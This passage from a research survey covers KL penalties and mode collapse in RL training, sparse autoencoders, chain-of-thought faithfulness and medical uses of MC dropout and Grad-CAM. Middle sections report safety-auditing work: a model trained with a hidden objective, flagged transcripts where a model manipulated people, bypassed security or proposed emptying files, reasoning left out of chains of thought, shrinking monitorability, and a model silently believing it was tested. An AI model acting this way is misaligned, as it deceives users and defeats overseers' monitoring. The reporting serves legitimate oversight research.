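Nobody can run this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues experimented with the language model Mixtral instead. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. The agent earned more reward when a second program judged the student's replies to be more positive. Under an ordinary KL penalty, the agent either ignored the penalty after finding a good strategy or never learned anything, so they fixed the total KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

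With 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. Much of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral also predicted more silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated Mixtral in the teacher's role above this agent 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

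A divergence of ten nats corresponds to behavior that Mixtral would show in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps replying with silence in even one in 22,000 human conversations, so they think the agent was further from people than from Mixtral. They didn't measure how people behave, and a silent teacher is a mild failure, but the experiment shows that a simple bad habit may need little divergence. Lengthening the conversations with the same total budget lowered the divergence per token but did not make silence less common. Low divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a model still behaves like its reference.

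One proposal is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking a person for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a model's divergence from the people being imitated is never larger than its divergence from this imitator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### Collapse onto a few answers

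A short proof seems to show that the KL penalty keeps a model's answers varied. The optimal model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by an exponential and then rescaled, and none of these factors is zero. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) conclude in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that the optimal model cannot collapse onto a few outputs.

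The proof correctly shows that every answer stays possible, but an answer can be so unlikely that it never appears in practice. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and score 1 and 0.9. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.01, the optimum gives the first answer about 22,000 times the probability of the second. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as the penalty weakens.

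When rewards are 1 or 0, the optimum under a KL penalty preserves variety among right answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this optimum multiplies the reference model's probability of every right answer by the same number. If the reference model gives two right answers probabilities of 6% and 2%, the optimum keeps their ratio at 3 to 1 for any penalty weight $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with the wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Without a penalty, a model that always gives the same right answer scores as well as the filtered model.

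Models trained this way often lose variety. They become more likely to solve a problem on one attempt, but sometimes less likely than the reference model to solve it at least once in many attempts. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the direction of the usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which they call the reverse KL. It averages over the trained model's own answers, so it stays small even when the model drops an answer altogether. If a model drops one of two equally likely answers, the reverse KL is only log 2, or 0.69, but the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, is infinite.

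The table shows the success rates, in percent, of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to write database queries. Bird is the test closest to the training data, and Spider is a second set of database questions. The mathematics column averages six tests that allowed between 8 and 64 attempts.

| Model | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
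| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No penalty (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

The reverse KL preserved some variety on Bird, made no difference on Spider and did worse than no penalty on mathematics. The forward KL did much better on tasks other than the training task. But the forward-KL method also applied the penalty only to problems that the model could already solve reliably, and used saved correct answers to rehearse them. When Li and colleagues used the same method with a divergence between the two, weighted towards the reverse KL, the model still scored 57.9 on mathematics. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the rehearsal rather than the direction of the KL.

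In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that GRPO collapses because reinforcement learning itself minimises a reverse KL towards a target that favours high rewards. In their account, the target shrinks to the single best answer when nothing in the objective rewards variety, and the penalty towards the reference model doesn't prevent this. The argument is plausible for the problems they studied, such as finding short routes, where one answer may be better than all the others. It doesn't hold for right-or-wrong rewards, because all right answers tie for best and the target includes them all.

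### Why the proof and the collapse are compatible

The proof describes the best of all possible distributions, which a network may be unable to represent. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is right if its first and last symbols match. The model being trained chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so its third symbol can't depend directly on the first. The easiest way for it to produce right sequences is to repeat one symbol. It gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222 when $\beta$ was 0.2, and 97% to 000 alone when $\beta$ was 0.1. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the six other right sequences.

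The direction of the KL matters here, because minimising the forward KL to the filtered model keeps more of the correct sequences. But the model trained this way was correct only about 39% of the time, barely better than the reference model's 35%. A model that can't represent the filtered distribution must lose either accuracy or variety, and the choice of divergence only determines which. Dymetman also found that a model able to represent that distribution still collapsed under gradient descent when the penalty was weak, so the network's limits are only part of the cause.

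Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, attribute part of the collapse to sampling noise. Suppose a model gives two right answers with a probability of 50% each. A small training sample will often contain more of one than the other, so the next version of the model might give them 60% and 40%, or the reverse. These shifts cancel out on average, but either one makes the model's answers less varied. Each new sample comes from the shifted model, so the answers lose their variety over many steps.

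Experiments have tested whether the reverse KL makes a model's answers less varied. One rewarded every answer equally, which gave the model no reason to prefer any of them, and its answers still became less varied. Another penalised every answer equally, and variety also fell over time, even though this penalises common answers most often. The reverse KL cannot be the cause in these experiments, because repeated training on the model's own samples is enough to reduce variety.

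*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a small transformer trained to find paths through a network of 100 points. Without a penalty, the model kept losing variety after it reached perfect accuracy on the training problems, until it gave only one path for each pair of points. The ordinary KL penalty kept its paths varied but made it somewhat less accurate.

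The usual KL penalty can pull a model back towards variety by counteracting the drift that noise causes, but it can still fail to preserve that variety. Developers often keep the penalty weak so that the model can earn more reward, and training then rewards almost nothing but accuracy.

Huang and colleagues designed a penalty to avoid this trade-off. It compares the trained and reference models only on their right answers, after rescaling each model's probabilities for those answers to add up to one. The trained model is therefore penalised for favouring one right answer, but not for making all of them more likely by the same factor. In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this gave higher accuracy than an ordinary penalty that preserved a similar amount of variety. The new penalty is also a reverse KL, which is further evidence that the direction of the KL isn't the whole problem.

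### Keeping or dropping the penalty

The penalty has better support for some narrower purposes. Reinforcement learning often estimates the value of an answer from samples that an earlier version of the model produced, and these estimates become unreliable as the model moves away from that version. Researchers limited KL divergence for this reason before RLHF existed, and the reason applies even when the reward is correct. Shah and colleagues' result on training with old samples is consistent with this, although their penalty measured divergence from the reference model rather than the earlier version.

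The evidence that the penalty limits forgetting is mixed. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with a reverse KL penalty kept more of its earlier successes on Bird than the models without a penalty, but not on Spider, and its performance on mathematics fell the most. The penalty compares the trained model with the reference model only on the training prompts, so any protection elsewhere is indirect. Huang and colleagues found more support for the penalty. Their model trained without one was more accurate on problems like its training data but collapsed on a much harder set, where models with a penalty did better.

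Some developers of reasoning models drop the penalty because, as Dymetman reports, they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Their models have to write text that the reference model would rarely produce, and a penalty on the whole text discourages that. They also need less protection against reward errors when a program checks the final answer, because the program can accept a wrong answer but can't give it 1,000 points. If the nonsense string earned at most 1 point, using it in 1% of answers would add at most 0.01 to the average reward instead of 10.

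Capping a reward isn't always safe. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, which would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming enormous if its reward were capped. Dropping the KL penalty also has a drawback, even when the reward is reliable. DAPO, a training recipe without the penalty, raised Llama's success rate on Bird with one attempt from 42.4% to 60.0%, but lowered its success rate on Spider with 16 attempts from 93.2% to 76.7%.

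Wang and colleagues suggest that whether a KL penalty helps depends on the reference model. If the reference model already gives a good range of correct answers, staying close to it preserves them and helps on new problems. The penalty mostly preserves mistakes when the reference model rarely finds the correct answer.

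## Have newer methods for reading language models lost their original justification?

Two newer methods for reading language models have lost their original justification. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's internal activity as a short list of active features, which many researchers hoped were the model's own units, but experiments in 2025 found that the list depends on the autoencoder's size and random starting point. Written chains of thought seemed to show how a model reached its answer, but models often don't mention a hint that changed their answer. Both methods remain in use, based on newer justifications that claim less and that researchers are still testing.

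### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it reads. Some belong to neurons, the individual units inside a layer, and others to the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. Researchers first tried to interpret neurons one at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known example in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, as a direction that overlaps slightly with the directions for other concepts.

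A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f$ in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, for example by keeping only the 32 largest. Researchers call each entry of $f$ a latent, and each latent has its own direction in the activation space, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises

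$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f),$$

where $S$ grows as more latents become active. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers read the passages that activate it. One might respond only to percent signs, another to adverbs such as "often".

If a network stores its concepts as directions and uses only a few at a time, the best sparse reconstruction should find those directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, quote the resulting goal, to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". With a complete list, developers might even be able to check that a model will never lie.

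The training objective doesn't guarantee such a list. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, and that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one. For a blue square, $x$ is their sum. An SAE with six latents, one per property, rebuilds $x$ with two activations of 1. An SAE with nine latents, one per combination, rebuilds it equally well with a single activation of $\sqrt{2}$. If $S$ adds up the activations, the penalty is 2 for the first SAE and 1.41 for the second, so training favours the "blue square" latent even though the network has no such unit.

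### The tests of 2025

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They paired each of the 32,768 latents in one SAE with a latent in the other, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

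The unshared latents were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation predicted its activity well, but the most similar latent in the other SAE did something unrelated. Even among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Each run might be finding a different part of one long list of features. If larger SAEs simply covered more of the list, they should overlap more from run to run, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlapped less. That result fits better if larger SAEs find more of the rare features, because the latents that fired least often were the ones that other runs failed to find. In either case, a single SAE finds only part of the list.

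Leask and colleagues reached the same conclusion by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, mostly trained on GPT-2. Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one usually improved the reconstruction if the latent pointed in a new direction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. They then trained another SAE on the latents' directions, which split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The latents are therefore neither complete nor indivisible, and they advise choosing whichever SAE size suits the task. They are unsure whether any canonical set of units exists.

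In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) borrowed the randomisation test from research on saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A separate language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, then used it to judge whether highlighted words activated the latent. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. A control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared scored near chance, which shows that the method can produce low scores.

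A random network still passes along information about which word it has just read, so an SAE can find a latent for "the word *dog*" and a judge can explain it correctly. The high scores are accurate, but they don't show that the latent reflects anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues did find that latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while those in random models stayed tied to one word or a few. The scores didn't measure this difference. The gap in scores between trained and random models was also wider for the smallest models, and earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. This result therefore counts against a popular way of grading SAEs more than against SAEs themselves.

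In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested classifiers built from SAE latents on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations with weights fitted to labelled examples, beat these classifiers, especially on prompts unlike the training examples. The team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a wider move at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which researchers can measure whether a method helps.

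### What SAEs are still good for

The instability depends on the kind of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with an older design, found that more than 90% of latents recurred between runs, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this design is more stable. But stability is weak evidence that the latents are the model's own units. In the colour-and-shape example, every run could produce a "blue square" latent, because the penalty favours it each time.

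Their better reply is that a probe only finds what someone has already labelled, whereas an SAE may reveal something nobody thought to look for. Anthropic tested this in March 2025 with a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a monthly summary of papers, a later comparison of eight auditing techniques found that analysing SAE latents and analysing the training data were the most effective. The comparison was not blind, and searching the latents by keyword required knowing what to look for, which weakens the reply somewhat. One team also found the objective without SAEs, though it had the training data, and a team that could only prompt the model failed.

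Developers have since used SAEs to search training records. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that flags any transcript in which a chosen latent's activation exceeds its 99th percentile. The pipeline found episodes in which the model manipulated people or bypassed security. For this use, the latent only has to pick out transcripts worth reading, because a person can then check what the model did.

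The latents' labels need more support. In one flagged transcript, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest". The latent might indicate something like guilt in the model, or only the topic of the sentence. In either case, the transcript shows that the model proposed emptying the files.

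The original rationale has failed because researchers measured the promised property and did not find it. The replacement rationale, that the methods provide what Paulo and Belrose call a "pragmatically useful decomposition", rests on the methods' track record. It supports using them to search for problems, but not the older plan of listing every feature and confirming that a dangerous one is absent, since the list is known to have gaps.

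### Whether networks needed untangling

In autumn 2026 several researchers questioned superposition, the reason for building SAEs. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits the circuit that introduced the idea, which he and Chris Olah found in 2019. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons. He also retrained the same image classifier with modern architectural changes, keeping its size and data the same. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that such percentages depend on what counts as a single concept.

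Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show that a neuron can seem to mix unrelated concepts more than it does. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron's output makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

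In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons could also be used to tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The question Heap and colleagues raised applies to this second result, since a description can predict activity without showing that the activity matters. The first result is less open to that question because it measures the effect on the model's predictions.

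These results don't yet make SAEs unnecessary. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If so, SAEs would keep their purpose there, in the residual stream. In practical tests, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search steered a model about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but they usually detected harmful text less well than a classifier with labelled examples. Google DeepMind had reached a similar conclusion about SAEs.

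### What written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. It is much easier to read than a list of latents, and models that write one solve harder problems, so it was natural to treat it as a record of the model's reasoning.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers, for example by giving them sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across a set of tasks. The models' explanations argued for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

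Yanda Chen and colleagues ran similar tests in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They put a hint in the prompt and examined the cases in which it had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. So if a chain of thought doesn't mention an influence, a reader cannot conclude that there was none. The tests provide less evidence about the steps a model does write, which may still help it reach its answer.

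### Reasoning that a model has to write down

In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, lead author of the Bayesian proof for the KL penalty, and many colleagues offered a different reason to read chains of thought. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next token. If each layer could carry out one instruction, a model with 30 layers could follow 30 instructions internally, but to follow 100 it would have to write down intermediate results and read them back. On hard enough tasks, part of the reasoning must therefore pass through the text, where a monitor may be able to read it.

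This rationale doesn't require a chain of thought to be complete, and it doesn't cover easy tasks. It therefore mostly doesn't apply to the hint tests, since a model can adopt a suggested answer without a long calculation.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, provide some evidence for that reading. At each step $a$ of a chain of thought, they made the model continue 50 times from that point and counted how often it reached its original answer. If $s$ is the text so far and $V$ the probability of reaching that answer, the step's importance is

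$$A(s,a) = V(s \text{ followed by } a) - V(s).$$

A step counted as consequential if it probably changed $V$ by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, a sentence about whether the problem had been set up wrongly had no effect on $V$. A very similar sentence, about the coordinates of one point, uncovered a sign error and raised $V$ from about 52% to 94%.

They then gave a small reasoning model 100 moral dilemmas in which most people thought the author was in the wrong, with and without a cue suggesting the opposite. The cue raised the model's agreement with the suggested answer from 37% to 95%. Only 15% of responses with the cue contained at least one consequential step, compared with 58% without it, so the cue had mostly settled the answer before the reasoning began. The pattern also fits the mathematics results, where responses to the hardest problems nearly always had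 a consequential step and responses to easy ones often had none.

But a low score doesn't prove that the writing was unnecessary. If a model would work out the same intermediate result on every attempt, writing it down adds nothing to $V$, even if the model could not finish without it. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, but they conclude that larger models and models with a reasoning mode do better because they have effectively solved more problems before starting to write. Their measurements don't establish that. The 50 continuations include all the remaining reasoning, so a high value at the first step shows only that the model reliably reaches the correct answer after writing out the rest. Testing whether it needed the text would require making it answer without any.

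They also found that the consequential steps in a chain of thought are hard to identify from the text alone when the final answer is right. They trained language models as critics to pick out these steps. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, 55–60% of the steps the critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the maximum that measurement noise allowed. In responses that ended in a right answer, the figure was 8–16%, although about 72% was possible. Untrained judges did much worse. This matters most for methods that grade each step of a solution. A safety monitor has an easier task, because it needs the text to mention something alarming but doesn't need to identify which sentence decided the outcome.

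A new rationale for reading chains of thought has replaced the first, but it depends on how much a model can do without writing, and that amount is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Korbak's argument can remain correct but apply to fewer of the tasks that developers want to monitor.

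### Translating activations into text

In an update published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction. The team had mainly tried to explain fully how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read a model's activations directly.

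Some of the new tools produce text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the SAE's list of latents with a written description. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study and are rewarded during training for accurate reconstruction. Auditors used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

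The rationale is that if a second network can rebuild the activation from a description, the description must contain information about it. That seems right, but only the second network has to be able to use that information, and a person may read the same words differently. The two networks could come to use a phrase as a code for something else and still reconstruct the activation equally well. Starting from a model that already uses words in their ordinary senses makes this less likely, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They also state that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions.

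The auditors could check a surprising description with other methods before relying on it. There is less opportunity for such checks when a monitor reads many conversations. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

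## How widely are these techniques still used, and why?

Monte Carlo dropout and Grad-CAM were the most common methods of their kind in recent reviews of medical AI research. Developers of language models disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. Some evidence suggests that researchers keep these methods because they require few resources, are useful, or have no clearly better alternative. The idea that reviewers or regulators demand them is mostly conjecture.

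### Counts from medical research

*Artificial intelligence uncertainty quantification in radiotherapy applications* (Wahid, Kaffey and colleagues, 2024) found 56 studies, published up to January 2024, that measured the uncertainty of AI models used in radiotherapy. MC dropout made up 32% of the methods in those studies, and ensembles made up 16%.

Failure detection, or flagging outputs that are probably wrong, made up 60% of the applications reported in these studies, and dropout's track record is best there. In only a few studies did researchers try to detect unfamiliar inputs, the use that depends most on the Bayesian rationale. In 77% of the 56 studies, they didn't specify whether they measured epistemic uncertainty or noise in the data. So the popularity of MC dropout doesn't show that researchers rely on the theory behind it equally often.

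Three reviews counted explanation methods. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) included only studies that tried to explain or interpret their models. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) did not have this requirement.

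| Field | Studies | Used any explanation method | Used Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental images | 61 | 61 | 36 |
| Photographs of the mouth | 127 | 47 | 31 |
| MRI scans of brain tumours | 213 | 40 | No count, but among the most common |

Some studies in the dental review used several explanation methods, and Grad-CAM made up 47.4% of the 76 total uses. Grad-CAM appeared in 24.4% of all the oral cancer studies, or about two thirds of those that used any explanation method. Researchers who explain their models therefore usually choose Grad-CAM, but in the two broader reviews most researchers offered no explanation.

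These figures measure use in published research, not in hospitals. Goodmaker and colleagues found no study that had evaluated its model prospectively in a clinic, and Wahid and colleagues note that radiotherapy departments routinely use relatively few AI tools.

Frequent use alone does not show that a method is flawed. Grad-CAM, for example, passed the randomisation tests that guided backpropagation failed. More worryingly, none of the 61 studies in the dental review tested faithfulness. In 56 of them, researchers checked whether the explanation pointed to a plausible place, mostly by eye. Al-Hammad and colleagues warn that a heat map over the expected part of the mouth may reassure a clinician without showing that the model used that part.

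### The KL penalty in recent training recipes

There seems to be no comparable count for the KL penalty, so the evidence comes from individual training recipes, which disagree.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty. The paper reports that it preserved variety in the model's outputs better than two other measures and made training more stable. As training went on, the penalty tended to dominate the loss until the model hardly changed, so the reference model was reset from time to time. The paper acknowledges that four other recent works had argued for removing the penalty.

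*Ring-Zero* (2026), a recipe for a model with a trillion parameters, also gives stability as the reason for using the penalty. In a test on a smaller model without the penalty, the probabilities that the training software computed for the model's answers drifted away from those computed when the model generated them, and then the reward crashed. Neither problem occurred with the penalty.

In other experiments, removing the penalty involved a trade-off or had little effect. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles both images and text learned reasoning tasks faster without the penalty, but did worse on general tests and trained less steadily. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) describes the penalty as "critical to preserving the base model's capabilities", yet removing it made relatively little difference to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. That comparison used only mathematics tests, so it is weak evidence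 about whether the model kept its other abilities.

The least favourable result concerns errors in the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one language model scored the answers of another in training, which learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The researchers first trained without a KL penalty, then added one at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar exploitation at every strength. The researchers note that Gao's group also found no measurable gain in true reward from the penalty.

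None of the reasons for keeping the penalty in these recipes requires the trained model to be a Bayesian posterior. A developer who wants to avoid a crash can test whether the penalty helps, as *Ring-Zero* did. But five recipes are too few to show how common the penalty is across the field.

### How recent papers repeat the old rationale

A technique's rationale can survive as little more than a label. In their June 2026 paper on a system for scoring HER2, a breast-cancer marker, Shen and colleagues call MC dropout "a Bayesian approximation technique" and cite Gal and Ghahramani, but they cite none of the criticism of that claim.

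The score they actually use is their own. They run the network once with dropout off to get its confidence in a reading, then 256 times with dropout on, and compute

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{confidence with dropout off}}{\text{standard deviation of confidence with dropout on}}.$$

A confidence of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05 give a score of 18. The system accepts a reading only if its score is above the threshold for its HER2 class, which is 12.1 for class 0, 16.2 for 1+, 11.6 for 2+ and 21.2 for 3+. A score of 18 is therefore enough for any class except 3+.

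Gal and Ghahramani's derivation contains no such ratio and does not explain why one class should need almost twice the threshold of another. Shen and colleagues chose the thresholds on validation data, aiming to catch more than 30% of the errors while keeping as many correct readings as possible. They then tested the thresholds on samples from other patients. The reported percentages imply that the filter withheld 48 of the 412 test readings, 24 wrong and 24 correct. With looser thresholds, it caught 20.2% of the errors and withheld 3.6% of the correct readings. A laboratory could use these figures to choose between the two settings without knowing anything about posteriors.

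Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*, repeat more of the theory. Their networks estimate breast density from mammograms, and the severity of an eye disease and knee arthritis. They write that 50 dropout passes sample from an approximate posterior, and that the variance among the passes reflects epistemic uncertainty. But their severity score is the average of the passes, and they support it by showing that it agreed better with experts' rankings and measurements. They also fixed the dropout rates at 10% or 20%, so Osband's objection applies to the variance.

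Wahid and colleagues are more careful, writing only that MC dropout and ensembles are "suggested to be grounded in Bayesian principles".

Lipton and Steinhardt describe a related process in which readers take speculation as authoritative because it appears in a scientific paper. Their main example is batch normalisation. Its inventors gave the existing term "covariate shift" a new meaning, and their paper became Google Scholar's first result for the term. By contrast, Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper that introduced dropout for keeping its speculation, a comparison with sexual reproduction, in a separate "Motivation" section.

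The Bayesian account of dropout came with a derivation. Later papers usually reduce that derivation to half a sentence and a citation, which is too short to state its conditions.

### Testing the explanations

MC dropout is probably popular partly because it takes little computation. It requires training only one network, whereas an ensemble of ten requires training all ten. Hoebel and colleagues describe it as computationally efficient. Grad-CAM also takes little computation, since it needs only one gradient computation per map. Ready-made software may also contribute to the popularity of these methods, but this is conjecture, because none of these reviews included a survey of researchers' reasons for choosing a method.

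Saving computation doesn't explain every choice. Shen and colleagues had already trained five networks and combined their predictions, so they could have measured disagreement among the five with little extra computation. They ran 256 dropout passes instead, which took more computation but may have been sensible, because five predictions give only a rough estimate of spread. The KL penalty also adds computation, because the software has to run the reference model on every sampled answer.

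Copying plausibly explains the continued use of one version of the penalty. Tang and Munos found that several open-source projects put the K3 estimate in the loss, where its gradient is wrong. *Scaling Up RL* prints the K3 formula as if it were the definition of the intended divergence, and also subtracts it from the training objective. How the formula spread is conjecture. Developers could have copied code from one another, or each could have taken the formula from the paper that introduced GRPO.

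The mistake is also easy to miss. When Shah and colleagues put K3 in the loss, training stayed stable, so a developer who copied that version would have little reason to look for a bug.

Convention can be a good reason to use a technique in research, because a familiar method makes it easier to compare a new idea with earlier results. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a KL penalty in training and explains its choice of algorithm by calling it "a popular baseline", though that explanation may not have been meant to cover the penalty in particular.

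There is little evidence that pressure from reviewers or regulators keeps saliency maps in use. Goodmaker and colleagues call explanations essential for clinical adoption and expect them to help regulators examine a model, but this is their opinion and not a measurement. Of the 213 peer-reviewed studies that Brak and colleagues included, 173 used no explanation method, which suggests that reviewers do not generally insist on one. Individual journals or regulators may still do so.

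Reviewers may have more influence on whether a paper includes theory. Lipton recalls a more experienced colleague advising him to add equations to a paper, because reviewers tend to see them as a sign of technical depth. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests why an author might keep a derivation that the experiments don't need.

The explanation that researchers had no clearly better alternative has more support. Al-Hammad and colleagues stress that frequent use doesn't make Grad-CAM the best method, and they found no planned comparisons of its faithfulness with that of other methods. A dental researcher would therefore have had little evidence for choosing a different one. Grad-CAM had also done well in the comparisons by Saporta and colleagues and by Poolpol and colleagues.

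Ensembles often, but not always, give better uncertainty scores than MC dropout, and they take more computation. Wahid and colleagues call for more work on conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on held-out cases to choose a set of answers that will include the right one at a stated rate. This method doesn't need a posterior, but its usual guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones, so it wouldn't solve the problem of the unusual scan either.

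The remaining explanation is that researchers who use a method don't read the work that criticises it, and Shen and colleagues' reference list fits this. But criticism sometimes crosses between fields. Al-Hammad and colleagues, writing in a dental journal, cite the 2018 randomisation tests. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* reports dropout's flat uncertainty but still calls the method a Bayesian baseline, which ignorance of the problem cannot explain. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI researchers cite these criticisms, though medical researchers have made similar measurements.

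### Contradicted claims in medicine

Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, studied how later articles cited two well-known 1993 papers on vitamin E. Both papers reported observational studies, in which the researchers did not decide who took the supplements, and found that people who took them had about a 40% lower risk of heart disease. In 2000, a large trial called HOPE, which randomly assigned people to take vitamin E or not, found no benefit.

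Two readers independently rated articles that cited either of the 1993 papers in three different years. The table gives the percentage of articles with each view of vitamin E:

| View of vitamin E | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 77.4 | 57.1 | 50.0 |
| Equivocal | 20.8 | 28.6 | 16.1 |
| Unfavourable | 1.9 | 14.3 | 33.9 |

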